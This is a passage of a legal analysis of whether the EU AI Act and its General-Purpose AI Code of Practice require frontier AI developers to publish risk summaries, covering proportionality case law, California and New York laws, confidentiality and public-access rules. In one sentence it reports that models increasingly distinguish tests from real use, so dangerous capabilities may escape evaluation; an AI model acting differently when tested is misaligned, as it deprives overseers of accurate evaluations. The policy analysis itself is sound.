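Opponents of publication say that a code of practice explains how to carry out existing duties and cannot create new ones. The phrase "proper application" supports them, because one can only apply a rule that already exists. Article 95 also supports them. It provides for voluntary codes of *conduct*, through which companies can apply the rules for high-risk systems to other AI systems. The legislature said there that it wanted companies to do more than the law requires, but it did not say so in Article 56.

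Advocates reply that under paragraph 2 a code must cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so it may cover more. That is correct, but "at least" describes the subjects a code covers. If drafters added a subject that neither article mentions, and companies signed up to it, Article 55 would still impose the same duties on a company that had not signed. The phrase also does not specify which subjects to add.

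EU case law on binding measures supports the same conclusion. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a job-vacancy network, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use an implementing act to specify a law in more detail, but not to supplement or amend it. The ruling does not apply directly to the Code, which is not an implementing act. But if the Commission cannot add to a law through a binding implementing act, it would be strange if independent experts could do so through a voluntary document.

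However, the objection has limits, because a code that could include only what the Act spells out would merely repeat it. The safety chapter has provisions on risk tiers, independent outside evaluators, the allocation of responsibility within a company and protection for staff who report concerns, none of which Article 55 mentions.

A more workable test is whether a measure is a way of carrying out a duty in the Act. Using outside evaluators passes because they help a company assess its model. Publishing a summary can also pass, for example when it lets researchers find a flaw in the company's tests or lets other firms learn which attacks to prepare for. A commitment to publish executives' salaries would fail, even if it were desirable.

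Measure 10.2 passes this test almost automatically, because it applies only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The December 2024 draft was easier to attack, because it made publication the rule for every model and gave public understanding as one of its reasons. It was still defensible, because another reason it gave was that outside researchers can help mitigate risks. Critics disliked the necessity condition, but it made the commitment much harder to dismiss as an addition to the Act.

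Signing is also voluntary. A company that finds a measure excessive can refuse to sign and show compliance in another way, although it may then face more questions from the AI Office. The main drawback of an overreaching code is that fewer companies sign it. Before the drafting began, *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that providers might rely on in-house compliance if the Code was unattractive. It pointed to the EU's data protection law, under which regulators had approved only two transnational codes of conduct in six years.

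### What the industry objected to

Companies and trade groups have often said that the Code exceeds the Act, but few of their statements are about publishing risk documents. In August 2024, Padova and Thess advised the drafters to stay within the Act's scope, and gave interpreting copyright law as an example of going outside it. They also wanted the Code to follow the G7's Hiroshima code closely, as far as the Act allowed. Advocates of publication can cite that advice, since the Hiroshima code calls for public reports on safety evaluations. But Padova and Thess were concerned with consistent rules for companies that operate worldwide, and they also asked for trade secret protection.

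The most prominent complaint came from Meta. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he did not identify those measures. CCIA Europe had made a similar general complaint earlier that month, and its specific concerns were copyright and timing.

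Google came closer to raising the issue of publication. When its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced on 30 July 2025 that the company would sign the Code, he listed requirements that expose trade secrets among his worries about the Act and the Code. Such requirements could include publication, but they could equally involve disclosure to regulators or business customers. A day later, xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, called the copyright provisions an overreach.

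The two objections about publication, from unnamed providers and from the position paper in the German lobby register, were about the December 2024 draft, written before the drafters made the commitment to publish conditional. None of the July 2025 statements quoted here is specifically about the conditional version, so they are poor evidence that the industry considers Measure 10.2 unlawful.

### Permission and obligation

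A code of practice may include a publication measure. Article 56(4) allows a code to contain "commitments or measures" that serve its objectives, and a publication measure tied to systemic risk does so. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in August 2025 with Measure 10.2 in it, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought the measure did not belong in a code.

The Digital Services Act offers a precedent for including publication in a code. Its Article 45 provides for voluntary codes that "contribute to the proper application" of that law, with language similar to Article 56's about interested parties and regular reporting. In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national digital regulators accepted the Code of Conduct on Disinformation under that article. The code's signatories publish reports on their work in an online Transparency Centre. The comparison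 is imperfect because the Digital Services Act itself already contains many public reporting duties, but it does show that the EU institutions see nothing improper in a code that includes publication.

The argument that Article 56 obliges the AI Office to secure a publication measure fails. A code must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and neither article contains a duty to publish risk documents. An advocate would first have to show that Article 55 requires publication, which is what the argument is meant to prove. Article 56's other paragraphs only require the AI Office to consider international practice and people's interests. The AI Office could breach that duty by ignoring them altogether, but the successive drafts show that the drafters debated publication at length.

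Article 56 does not oblige providers themselves to publish. None of its first five paragraphs places that duty on them, and under paragraph 7 the AI Office "may invite" them to adhere to a code. Because a provider can decline the invitation, it cannot be bound by what the code should have included. If the Code had no publication measure, a provider that kept its Framework private would still not breach Article 56.

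Permission still helps advocates because it also covers a stronger measure than the present one. When the AI Office next has the Code reviewed, the drafters could restore the Seoul balancing test or make publication the rule for any model materially riskier than its predecessors. As the March 2025 draft noted, such an update would apply only to signatories that signed it.

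## The argument from proportionality

The open letter of July 2025 also appealed to proportionality, a principle of EU law. Supporters of publication can argue that a frontier model might help someone carry out a biological attack or shut down a power grid, and that its developer has already assessed those dangers and written them up for the AI Office. They can add that turning that file into a public summary takes little extra work and could expose a mistake before anyone is hurt. On this view, a duty to publish would be proportionate, and courts should read Article 55 as including it.

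The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a duty to publish summaries would pass the proportionality test. Whether it would depends on the benefits and burdens of publication. The second is that passing the test is a reason to think the duty exists.

### The three-part test

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), usually known as *Fedesa*. Makers and sellers of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The Court held that such a ban is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. If several appropriate measures are available, the authorities must choose the least onerous. The measure's disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to its aims. The Court upheld the ban, partly because it gives the legislature wide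 discretion in farming policy and overturns only manifestly inappropriate choices.

For AI models, the proportionality requirement comes from Article 56(2)(d), under which the Code's procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks must be "proportionate to the risks" and reflect their severity and probability. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written by experts, says that commitments should be suitable for their purpose, necessary for it, and not excessively burdensome in relation to it. This is the *Fedesa* test in slightly different words. The draft adds that commitments should be stricter for higher risk tiers and for uncertain risks of severe harm.

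The final Code, as the EU AI Office published it, drops the three-part wording and has a recital on proportionality instead.

Proportionality means different things in that recital and in the *Fedesa* test. Under the recital, a more dangerous model calls for more tests and a longer report. Under *Fedesa*, a public authority must not impose more on a company than the authority's aim requires. The recital concerns how much a company writes, so a signatory could satisfy it with a report of several hundred pages that only the AI Office reads. Supporters of publication still prefer the recital to *Fedesa*, since few risks are graver than those Model Reports cover.

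### Whether publication reduces risk

At the first step, a measure only has to be capable of contributing to its aim. The General Court of the European Union applied this requirement generously to another publication duty in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). Amazon was contesting the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms, which include a duty to keep a public, searchable register of advertisements. The court reasoned that the register might limit illegal content and help protect children, because consumers, the media and consumer groups could use it to check what a platform displays. The court did not ask for studies showing that such registers work.

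A public risk summary could help in a similar way. A virologist might notice that a company's biological tests cover only textbook knowledge, when much of the difficulty of making a weapon is in the laboratory work. A smaller developer might learn from a rival's summary that its own tests leave out a type of attack. Once a company publishes a promise, anyone can compare it with what the company later does.

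There is some evidence that outsiders find faults. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, reviewed the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published. He concluded that the companies mostly failed to explain how their results supported their claims that the models were safe. He could not have made that criticism if the companies had sent their results only to a regulator.

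OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company calls its "publicly available summary" under the Code, can be checked in the same way. The Code requires every signatory to set risk tiers for four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release.

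A reader can also compare the Code's rule on updates with OpenAI's. The Code lets a company skip a six-monthly update of its Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) have not changed. OpenAI lets itself skip the update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, which is looser. The company may have good answers to both points in the full document that the AI Office holds, but outsiders can at least ask about them.

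Published documents also let researchers compare companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the code's March 2025 draft with those leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and three other researchers, December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks.

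The 52% figure is the best available measure of what companies could learn from one another's frameworks. But it is based only on documents, so a company could score higher or lower than its actual practices deserve.

The sharpest disputes have been over whether companies kept their promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card (a short public account of a model) about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google denied the accusation.

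In February 2026 The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, similarly accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and its published policy appeared to require those safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

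In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could check the company's promise only because the company had published its policy. But a company that gets into trouble over a precise promise has a reason to make the next one vaguer, and companies that publish little give critics less to check.

Publicity doesn't reliably make companies more open either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Changes to the questions and the companies covered may explain part of the fall, but there is little sign in these scores that publishing them made the industry more open.

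Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that outsiders can contest a company's safety judgments only if they can see them. One of her examples comes from the system card (a longer kind of model card) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a dangerous-capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger, but it affects the results, and a reader who saw only the final score would not know about it.

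None of this work measures harm prevented. The catastrophes in question are rare or have never happened, so nobody can compare their frequency with and without publication. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected before release. That makes a second look at a company's methods more valuable, but it also means that a published summary could reassure people with results that don't hold outside the test.

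The evidence is still enough for the first step, because outsiders have found gaps and inconsistencies in published safety documents, and the General Court accepted a publication duty on less evidence. In the Code's recital on the precautionary principle, signatories also recognise that a lack of scientific data is a reason for care with systemic risks. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a company which keeps its summary private has failed to mitigate a risk.

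### Whether confidential access would do as well

The second step is harder for supporters, because publication is only one way for outsiders to check a company's work. If a confidential arrangement would reduce risk just as well, a company can argue that the law must prefer it.

The AI Office already receives the full documents, which are far more informative than a summary, but its ability to use them properly depends on its staff. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 people, only some of whom work on frontier safety. The chairs and vice-chairs had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole.

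If each of the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs expected has one leading model and updates its Model Report every six months, the AI Office will receive roughly 10 to 30 full reports a year, before counting new releases, Frameworks and incident reports. The Code's exceptions would lower that number somewhat. A team of specialists could read this many reports, but repeating the tests would be harder, because the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and a model may need several evaluations.

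So the Office could probably use help for now, but understaffing is mainly a reason to hire more people. If the necessity of publication depended on staffing, the case for it would weaken as the Commission recruited more specialists.

Independent evaluators are the next alternative, and they may be better at finding dangerous capabilities than readers of a summary because they test the model itself. The Code requires outside evaluation before release unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. After release, they get access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to its written reasoning where that exists.

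However, evaluators mostly see what the company lets them see. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they were up to the company. An evaluator who tests a model for hacking skills also cannot judge whether the company kept a promise about how it makes decisions.

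A third possibility is to share the documents with vetted researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does this for platform data and requires researchers to show that they can keep the data secure and confidential. The AI Act has no similar scheme for Model Reports, so legislators would have to create one.

Amazon proposed an arrangement of this kind in its case, saying the legislature could have opened the advertising register only to researchers and authorities. The General Court of the European Union answered that the aims would then be "more difficult to achieve", because consumers, the media and consumer groups would lose the chance to check advertisements themselves. It said this even though it applied a fairly demanding test to the disclosure of confidential information, namely whether another measure could reasonably achieve the aim equally well.

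Supporters of publication can use that reasoning, but three features of the case weaken the comparison. First, most people can judge an advertisement aimed at them, whereas a summary of biological evaluations is mainly useful to specialists, who could read it confidentially. Second, the register did not help anyone build a weapon, so the court had no comparable security risk to weigh. Third, the judges were reviewing a choice the legislature had made. They gave it wide discretion and said that, as far as Amazon's freedom to conduct a business was concerned, the existence of a milder alternative would not by itself make the rule unlawful. A court that read a publication duty into Article 55 would have no legislative choice to defer to.

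Under confidential access, companies cannot learn from each other's methods unless someone passes the lessons on. The AI Office could do this by publishing an overview of good practice, but an overview without names would not let anyone check whether a particular company had kept its commitments. The public also cannot judge whether the AI Office is doing its job, because if the Office accepts a weak safety case, only the Office and the company that wrote it will know.

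Publishing the full documents would therefore fail the necessity test, since much of their content helps only specialists or attackers. A summary is more likely to pass, particularly for a model that is materially riskier than its predecessors. Measure 10.2, which allows for removals and exemptions, is fairly well designed by this standard. Whether a summary is "necessary" under the Measure depends on which of the two readings of that word is adopted, and proportionality does not settle that.

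### What companies publish now

The third step is to weigh the burden on companies, which depends on what they would publish anyway. Most large developers already publish a general risk policy and some account of each major model. They often revise and rename these documents.

| Company | General risk policy | Accounts of individual models | Stated basis for the general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
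| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (2023) and Frontier Governance Framework (in use by July 2026) | System cards | Company policy for the first; California law and the Code for the second |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) and Frontier Compliance Framework (2025) | System cards | Company policy for the first; California law for the second |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework (2024) | Model cards and, for some models, separate safety reports | Company policy |
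| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Model cards | Seoul commitments |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Model cards | Seoul commitments |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025) | Model cards | Company policy |

Mistral is the only company that made the Seoul commitments and signed the Code's safety chapter but was not among the twelve whose frameworks Stelling's team scored in December 2025. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the Code but had already published a framework.

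The labels matter because a company can withdraw a voluntary policy at any time. OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it uses to comply with the law. Its Preparedness Framework describes its own approach to severe risks and in places goes beyond what the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is about twenty pages long and covers risk tiers, safeguards, security and internal responsibility. It serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary for the Code.

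The position is less clear for individual models. OpenAI treats the Code's Model Report as the equivalent of California's "transparency report" and says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting when a model launches. It does not say that a system card is its summary under Measure 10.2, although a detailed system card would probably contain everything the Measure requires.

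Companies appeal to proportionality too. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". In the same post, it cites its system cards and both frameworks as proof of its commitment to responsible AI, and does not object to publishing them. A company that advertises its disclosures would have trouble arguing that publishing a summary is an excessive burden.

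### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that, unlike the AI Act, require frontier developers to publish their risk management documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

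A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone with a weapon or evades its developer's control. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

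The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

| | California's SB 53, for large developers | Measure 10.2 of the Code |
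|---|---|---|
| General policy | Publish the framework itself | Publish a summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Individual models | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results by release | Publish a summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Removals | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance | Allowed for details that would undermine safeguards and for sensitive commercial information |
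| Explaining removals | Describe and justify them, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | Not required |
| Models that add no risk | No general exemption | Exempt if similarly safe or safer |

A developer that removes material must keep the complete version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. Like California's law, it requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million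 for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The two laws are useful evidence for an EU lawyer. Legislators in California had the same worries about secrecy and security, and they chose to require publication with redactions. They also set out the duty in detail, as the EU legislature did for large platforms.

### How much a European summary would add

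If a company must already publish a framework in California, summarizing the same material for European readers takes little extra work. OpenAI uses one document for both purposes. The summary also doesn't reveal anything new, because anyone can already read the California framework online.

The overlap isn't complete. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths. The computing thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but falls below California's threshold. This difference could matter even for the largest American companies, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computing power.

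The comparison with California does not fit some European firms. A developer with revenue of $200 million, or one whose models all fall below 10^26 operations, has no duty to publish a framework under SB 53. If the EU required a summary, such a firm would have to do work that American law does not require, with a smaller staff and perhaps a stronger need to keep its methods from richer competitors. The fact that OpenAI has already borne this burden is weak evidence that it would be light for a firm like this.

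The burden is still limited. A firm that has signed the Code writes a Framework and Model Reports for the AI Office whether or not it publishes anything. The extra work is shortening them, deciding what to remove and having a lawyer check the result. Small and mid-sized companies may also put less detail in their Model Reports, which leaves less to summarise. Publishing would be harder for a firm that has not signed, since it may have no such document to shorten.

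The General Court of the European Union has upheld heavier costs than these. Amazon complained that the Digital Services Act forced it to make complex changes to its computer systems, but it gave no estimate of what those changes would cost. The court held that consumer protection can justify even significant economic consequences for a company. It also observed that advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, so the advertising register covered a limited part of the business. A frontier developer could fairly reply that its models are its whole business. That is a reason to let it remove sensitive details, which Measure 10.2 already allows.

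An argument about European law is also weaker if it relies on American law, which can change. California could repeal SB 53, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If SB 53 were repealed or struck down, the added cost of a European summary would rise even though the AI Act had not changed.

On the evidence so far, a duty on frontier developers to publish short, redacted summaries for models that raise the level of risk would probably survive a proportionality challenge. Publication has plausible benefits, confidential access would provide only some of them, and the burden on most affected companies is modest. A duty to publish everything, or to publish for every model, would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

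### Why a proportionate duty is not yet a duty

None of this establishes the supporters' conclusion, because proportionality in EU law is a test of whether a measure is lawful. In *Fedesa* the Court of Justice described it as a condition that a ban must meet to be lawful. The Max-EuP 2012 encyclopedia entry *Principle of Proportionality* likewise treats it as a standard for reviewing EU rules and administrative decisions. It quotes *Schräder* (1989), in which the Court held that charges on businesses are "lawful provided that" they are appropriate and necessary. In both cases the Court was deciding whether an existing measure could stand. The same is true of Amazon's case, where Article 39 of the Digital Services Act already imposed the duty to keep a public register.

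If being proportionate were enough to show that a duty exists, the same reasoning would also establish many other duties. Annual independent audits of frontier developers might well be proportionate, and the Digital Services Act already requires them of large platforms. A licence for training the largest models might also be proportionate, as might compulsory insurance. The AI Act imposes none of these on model providers, and few people would say a court should add them because they are proportionate. Many duties could be proportionate responses to the same risk, and choosing among them is the legislature's job.

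The principle may even favour the companies when used as a guide to interpretation. Under *Fedesa*, the authorities must prefer the least onerous of several appropriate measures. Letting each provider choose its own safeguards is less onerous than adding a fixed duty to publish, so a judge who was unsure whether "mitigate" in Article 55 includes publication would need some other reason to conclude that it does.

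Supporters could reply that the state can also do too little. Under a German constitutional doctrine called the *Untermaßverbot*, the state breaches its duty to protect life if its measures fall below an effective minimum. Supporters could argue that an AI law which keeps the public ignorant of grave dangers falls below it. But the doctrine binds public authorities, and it generally leaves them to choose the means. At most, it would require the EU to strengthen its rules. It would not mean that a company breaches Article 55 by publishing nothing, and that article already requires testing, safeguards and cybersecurity under a regulator's supervision.

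Proportionality is much more useful to supporters for defending a publication duty than for establishing one. Providers told the Code's drafters in 2024 that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome. That complaint is weak against Measure 10.2 in its final form, and it would still be fairly weak against a firmer rule for materially riskier models, whether in a revised Code or in Article 55 itself. Neither the drafters nor the legislature has adopted such a rule, so supporters do not yet have a firmer duty to defend.

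## Confidentiality and public access to documents the Commission holds

Article 78 of the AI Act, which opponents of a publication duty can also cite, requires the Commission and other authorities to keep what they receive confidential. It does not stop a company from publishing its own risk documents or make everything in the Commission's files secret. EU law lets members of the public request documents from the Commission, so a Framework or Model Report could in principle be released even if the company that wrote it objects.

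### Whom the confidentiality rule binds

*Article 78* applies to the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in carrying out their tasks, and in particular protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
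- the effective implementation of the Act, for example through inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 53(7) applies this rule to model documentation, and Article 55(3) applies it to information that authorities obtain about systemic risks. The Code published by the EU AI Office applies the same safeguards to the documentation given to companies that build on a model. Article 78 protects the Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send under the Code, even if Article 55(3) does not cover them, because the AI Office obtains them in the course of supervising the Act.

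Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in the cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78(4) also preserves the authorities' powers to exchange information and issue warnings. For example, if a Model Report revealed an urgent danger to hospitals' computer systems, Article 78 would not prevent the Commission from warning the hospitals.

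A company could be called a "person involved in the application" of the Act because it has to comply with it, but it does not obtain its own risk assessment from anyone. Recital 167 gives the aim of the confidentiality rule as "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities", which has little to do with what a company publishes on its own website.

Other rules limit what a company can publish. It may have promised an outside evaluator confidentiality, or received classified information from a government. Publishing working instructions for defeating its safeguards would also create a risk that Article 55 requires it to mitigate.

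### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Under Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law firm Freshfields also stresses this last condition in its account of the EU's data-sharing rules.

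An unreleased training technique would usually qualify for protection, but a test result that the company has already published in a system card would not, even if it also appears in a confidential Model Report. *Transparent AI* (2023), an article on the Act's disclosure rules for high-risk systems, similarly argues that some technical details of AI do not qualify and that the protection has exceptions.

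An embarrassing test result is a harder case because, under the directive's preamble, information is valuable if its unlawful disclosure would be likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. A company could argue that a poor result qualifies. But the result's value would come from sparing the company criticism, which is a weak reason to withhold safety information.

Trade secret law would not prevent the legislature from requiring publication. As Margoni and King (2026) note, the Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure that is "required or allowed by Union law". It also leaves in place rules that require companies to disclose information to the public, or that allow EU institutions to release what companies have sent them.

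Security is a separate reason to withhold details, such as how filters work or how a company stores its model's weights. An attacker who knows how the weights are stored has a better chance of stealing them. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. A company can still report how often its safeguards failed in tests without explaining how to get past them.

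Today's safeguards are imperfect, and keeping their details private can at least slow an attacker down, though security engineers rightly distrust a protection that works only while nobody understands it. The company cannot waive this concern as it can waive its own trade secrets, because other people would suffer the harm. Measure 10.2 lets signatories remove both trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their summaries.

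### Whether confidentiality rules out a publication duty

The AI Office's duty to keep a document confidential gives a company only a weak argument that it need not publish the document itself. The legislature imposed both kinds of duty in the Digital Services Act (DSA), where Article 84 binds the Commission to professional secrecy even though large platforms must publish their risk reports. These duties are compatible because the secrecy rule protects only what a platform may leave out of the public version.

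Article 53 of the AI Act both makes documentation confidential (Article 53(7)) and requires providers to publish a summary of the content used for training (Article 53(1)(d)). So the confidentiality clause in Article 55 does not show that Article 55 lacks a publication duty.

Article 55(3) of the AI Act slightly strengthens the argument from contrast with the DSA. Where the DSA requires a company to publish a document, it also specifies what the company may remove. Article 55(3) covers only how recipients should handle the information they get, which suggests that the drafters had in mind a company giving a file to a regulator. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a defence of this arrangement, on the grounds that confidential disclosure to authorities protects trade secrets while "enabling meaningful oversight". That is a good reason to give regulators the full document, but it leaves open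 whether the public should get a shorter one.

### How a member of the public can ask

Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right of access to documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The right covers documents these institutions receive from companies as well as those they write, and requesters do not have to give a reason. It also applies to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A requester named Carvalho used it to ask which civil society groups had helped draft the Code.

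The right of public access covers only documents in the Commission's possession. A company that let AI Office staff read a report only on the company's own system might argue that the Commission did not hold it. Sending the Office a copy would remove that doubt.

A dispute over the social media platform X is the best guide to how the Commission might handle a request for a Model Report. In *X's DSA risk assessment*, Fanta (2023) asked the Commission, on behalf of the news site Follow the Money, for X's first risk assessment under the DSA. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration (poor or improper administration) by EU institutions, describes what followed in the *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*.

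| Step | Rule | X's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The institution replies within 15 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases | Request on 26 September 2023, refusal on 8 November |
| Consultation | The institution consults the outside author unless the answer is clear | The Commission presumed the whole report confidential |
| Confirmatory application | The requester asks for a review, with the same time limits for the reply | Second refusal in June 2024 |
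| Complaint or court action | The requester complains to the Ombudsman within two years or sues in the General Court within about two months | Complaint in September 2024, final decision in May 2026 |

The Commission often misses these deadlines. In another dispute about a company's commercial interests, the European Ombudsman recorded that the Commission issued its confirmatory decision almost four months late, after her office had begun an inquiry.

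After consulting the company, the Commission must make its own decision and release any parts of the document that no exception covers, even if the company objects. The company can go to court to stop the release. If the Commission refuses access, the General Court can annul the refusal, but the Commission then makes a new decision.

### Which exceptions would matter

The exceptions in Article 4 of the Regulation differ in strength. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, and no public interest in the information can outweigh that. In *Sison* (2007), the Court of Justice gave institutions wide discretion to decide whether disclosure would do so. A section of a Model Report on how far a model can assist with a biological weapon would probably stay secret on this ground.

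The exceptions for commercial interests and for inspections, investigations and audits are weaker because they do not apply when there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". In *LPN* (2013), the Court held that the requester must point to specific circumstances and cannot rely on the general value of transparency. Someone asking for a Model Report would do better to cite a known incident, or a contradiction between two of the company's public statements, than to say that frontier AI is important.

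### Medicines files and investigation files

In January 2020, the Court of Justice decided two cases about safety data that companies had sent to the European Medicines Agency. In *PTC Therapeutics*, the agency planned to release a redacted clinical study report on a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, but the company wanted the whole report kept secret. *Intervet* concerned toxicology studies on a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

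Both companies lost. The Court held that the agency could assess each document individually and did not have to presume it confidential. A company that objects must identify the sensitive passages and explain how their release would harm it. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. The Court found PTC's argument that rivals could use its report to win approval for their own products too general.

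The courts have been much more protective of investigation files. In *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), a state aid case, the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing any document in the file would harm the investigation. It later accepted similar presumptions for merger files in *Agrofert* (2012) and cartel files in *EnBW* (2014). When such a presumption applies, the Commission does not have to examine each document, and the requester must show that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that an overriding public interest requires its release.

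As the European Ombudsman explains, the laws behind these presumptions do not let outsiders see the file, and they bind the Commission to confidentiality. Public access would defeat the system those laws set up. So the outcome of a request for a Model Report depends heavily on whether a court would treat the report like a medicine's safety file or like evidence in a competition case.

### What happened to X's report

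The Commission refused public access to X's report, treating it like evidence in a competition case. It argued that the report became part of its investigation file as soon as it was received, that the DSA restricts access to that file, and that disclosure would damage trust between platforms and regulators. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho rejected these arguments and found maladministration.

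Her main reason was that the DSA obliges platforms to publish their risk reports, even during an investigation. X therefore could not expect the whole report to stay confidential, and the Commission should have examined it individually. She also rejected the claim that the Commission could not judge what was commercially sensitive unless X answered a consultation. She pointed out that, on that logic, no document written by an outside party could ever be disclosed.

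The dispute over the public interest may matter even more for AI. The Commission called an interest in checking a platform's compliance "private" and compared it to a defendant's interest in court proceedings. Anjinho disagreed because the risks of such services can threaten society, and she mentioned the fast pace of new AI tools as a reason for timely access. Her view is more convincing, because a journalist who asks whether a platform is dangerous is not protecting a personal legal position.

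But the Ombudsman's decisions are not binding, and the Commission refused to follow her recommendation. X published a redacted version of its report, as the DSA required, on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed and about fourteen months after Fanta's request. The access procedure ran for another year and a half without producing the full text.

The courts may still settle the wider issue. When the Ombudsman made her recommendation in November 2025, applicants in two General Court cases were challenging internal Commission rules that allow a presumption of secrecy for documents from DSA procedures.

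### How a request for a Model Report might fare

The Commission would have a stronger case for keeping a Model Report secret than it had for X's report. The AI Act does not require companies to publish their risk assessments, so Anjinho's main argument would not apply in the same form. Article 78 also gives the Commission a confidentiality rule to rely on. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules would let companies under investigation see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. If adopted, these rules would help the Commission argue that the public should not get easier access than the company itself.

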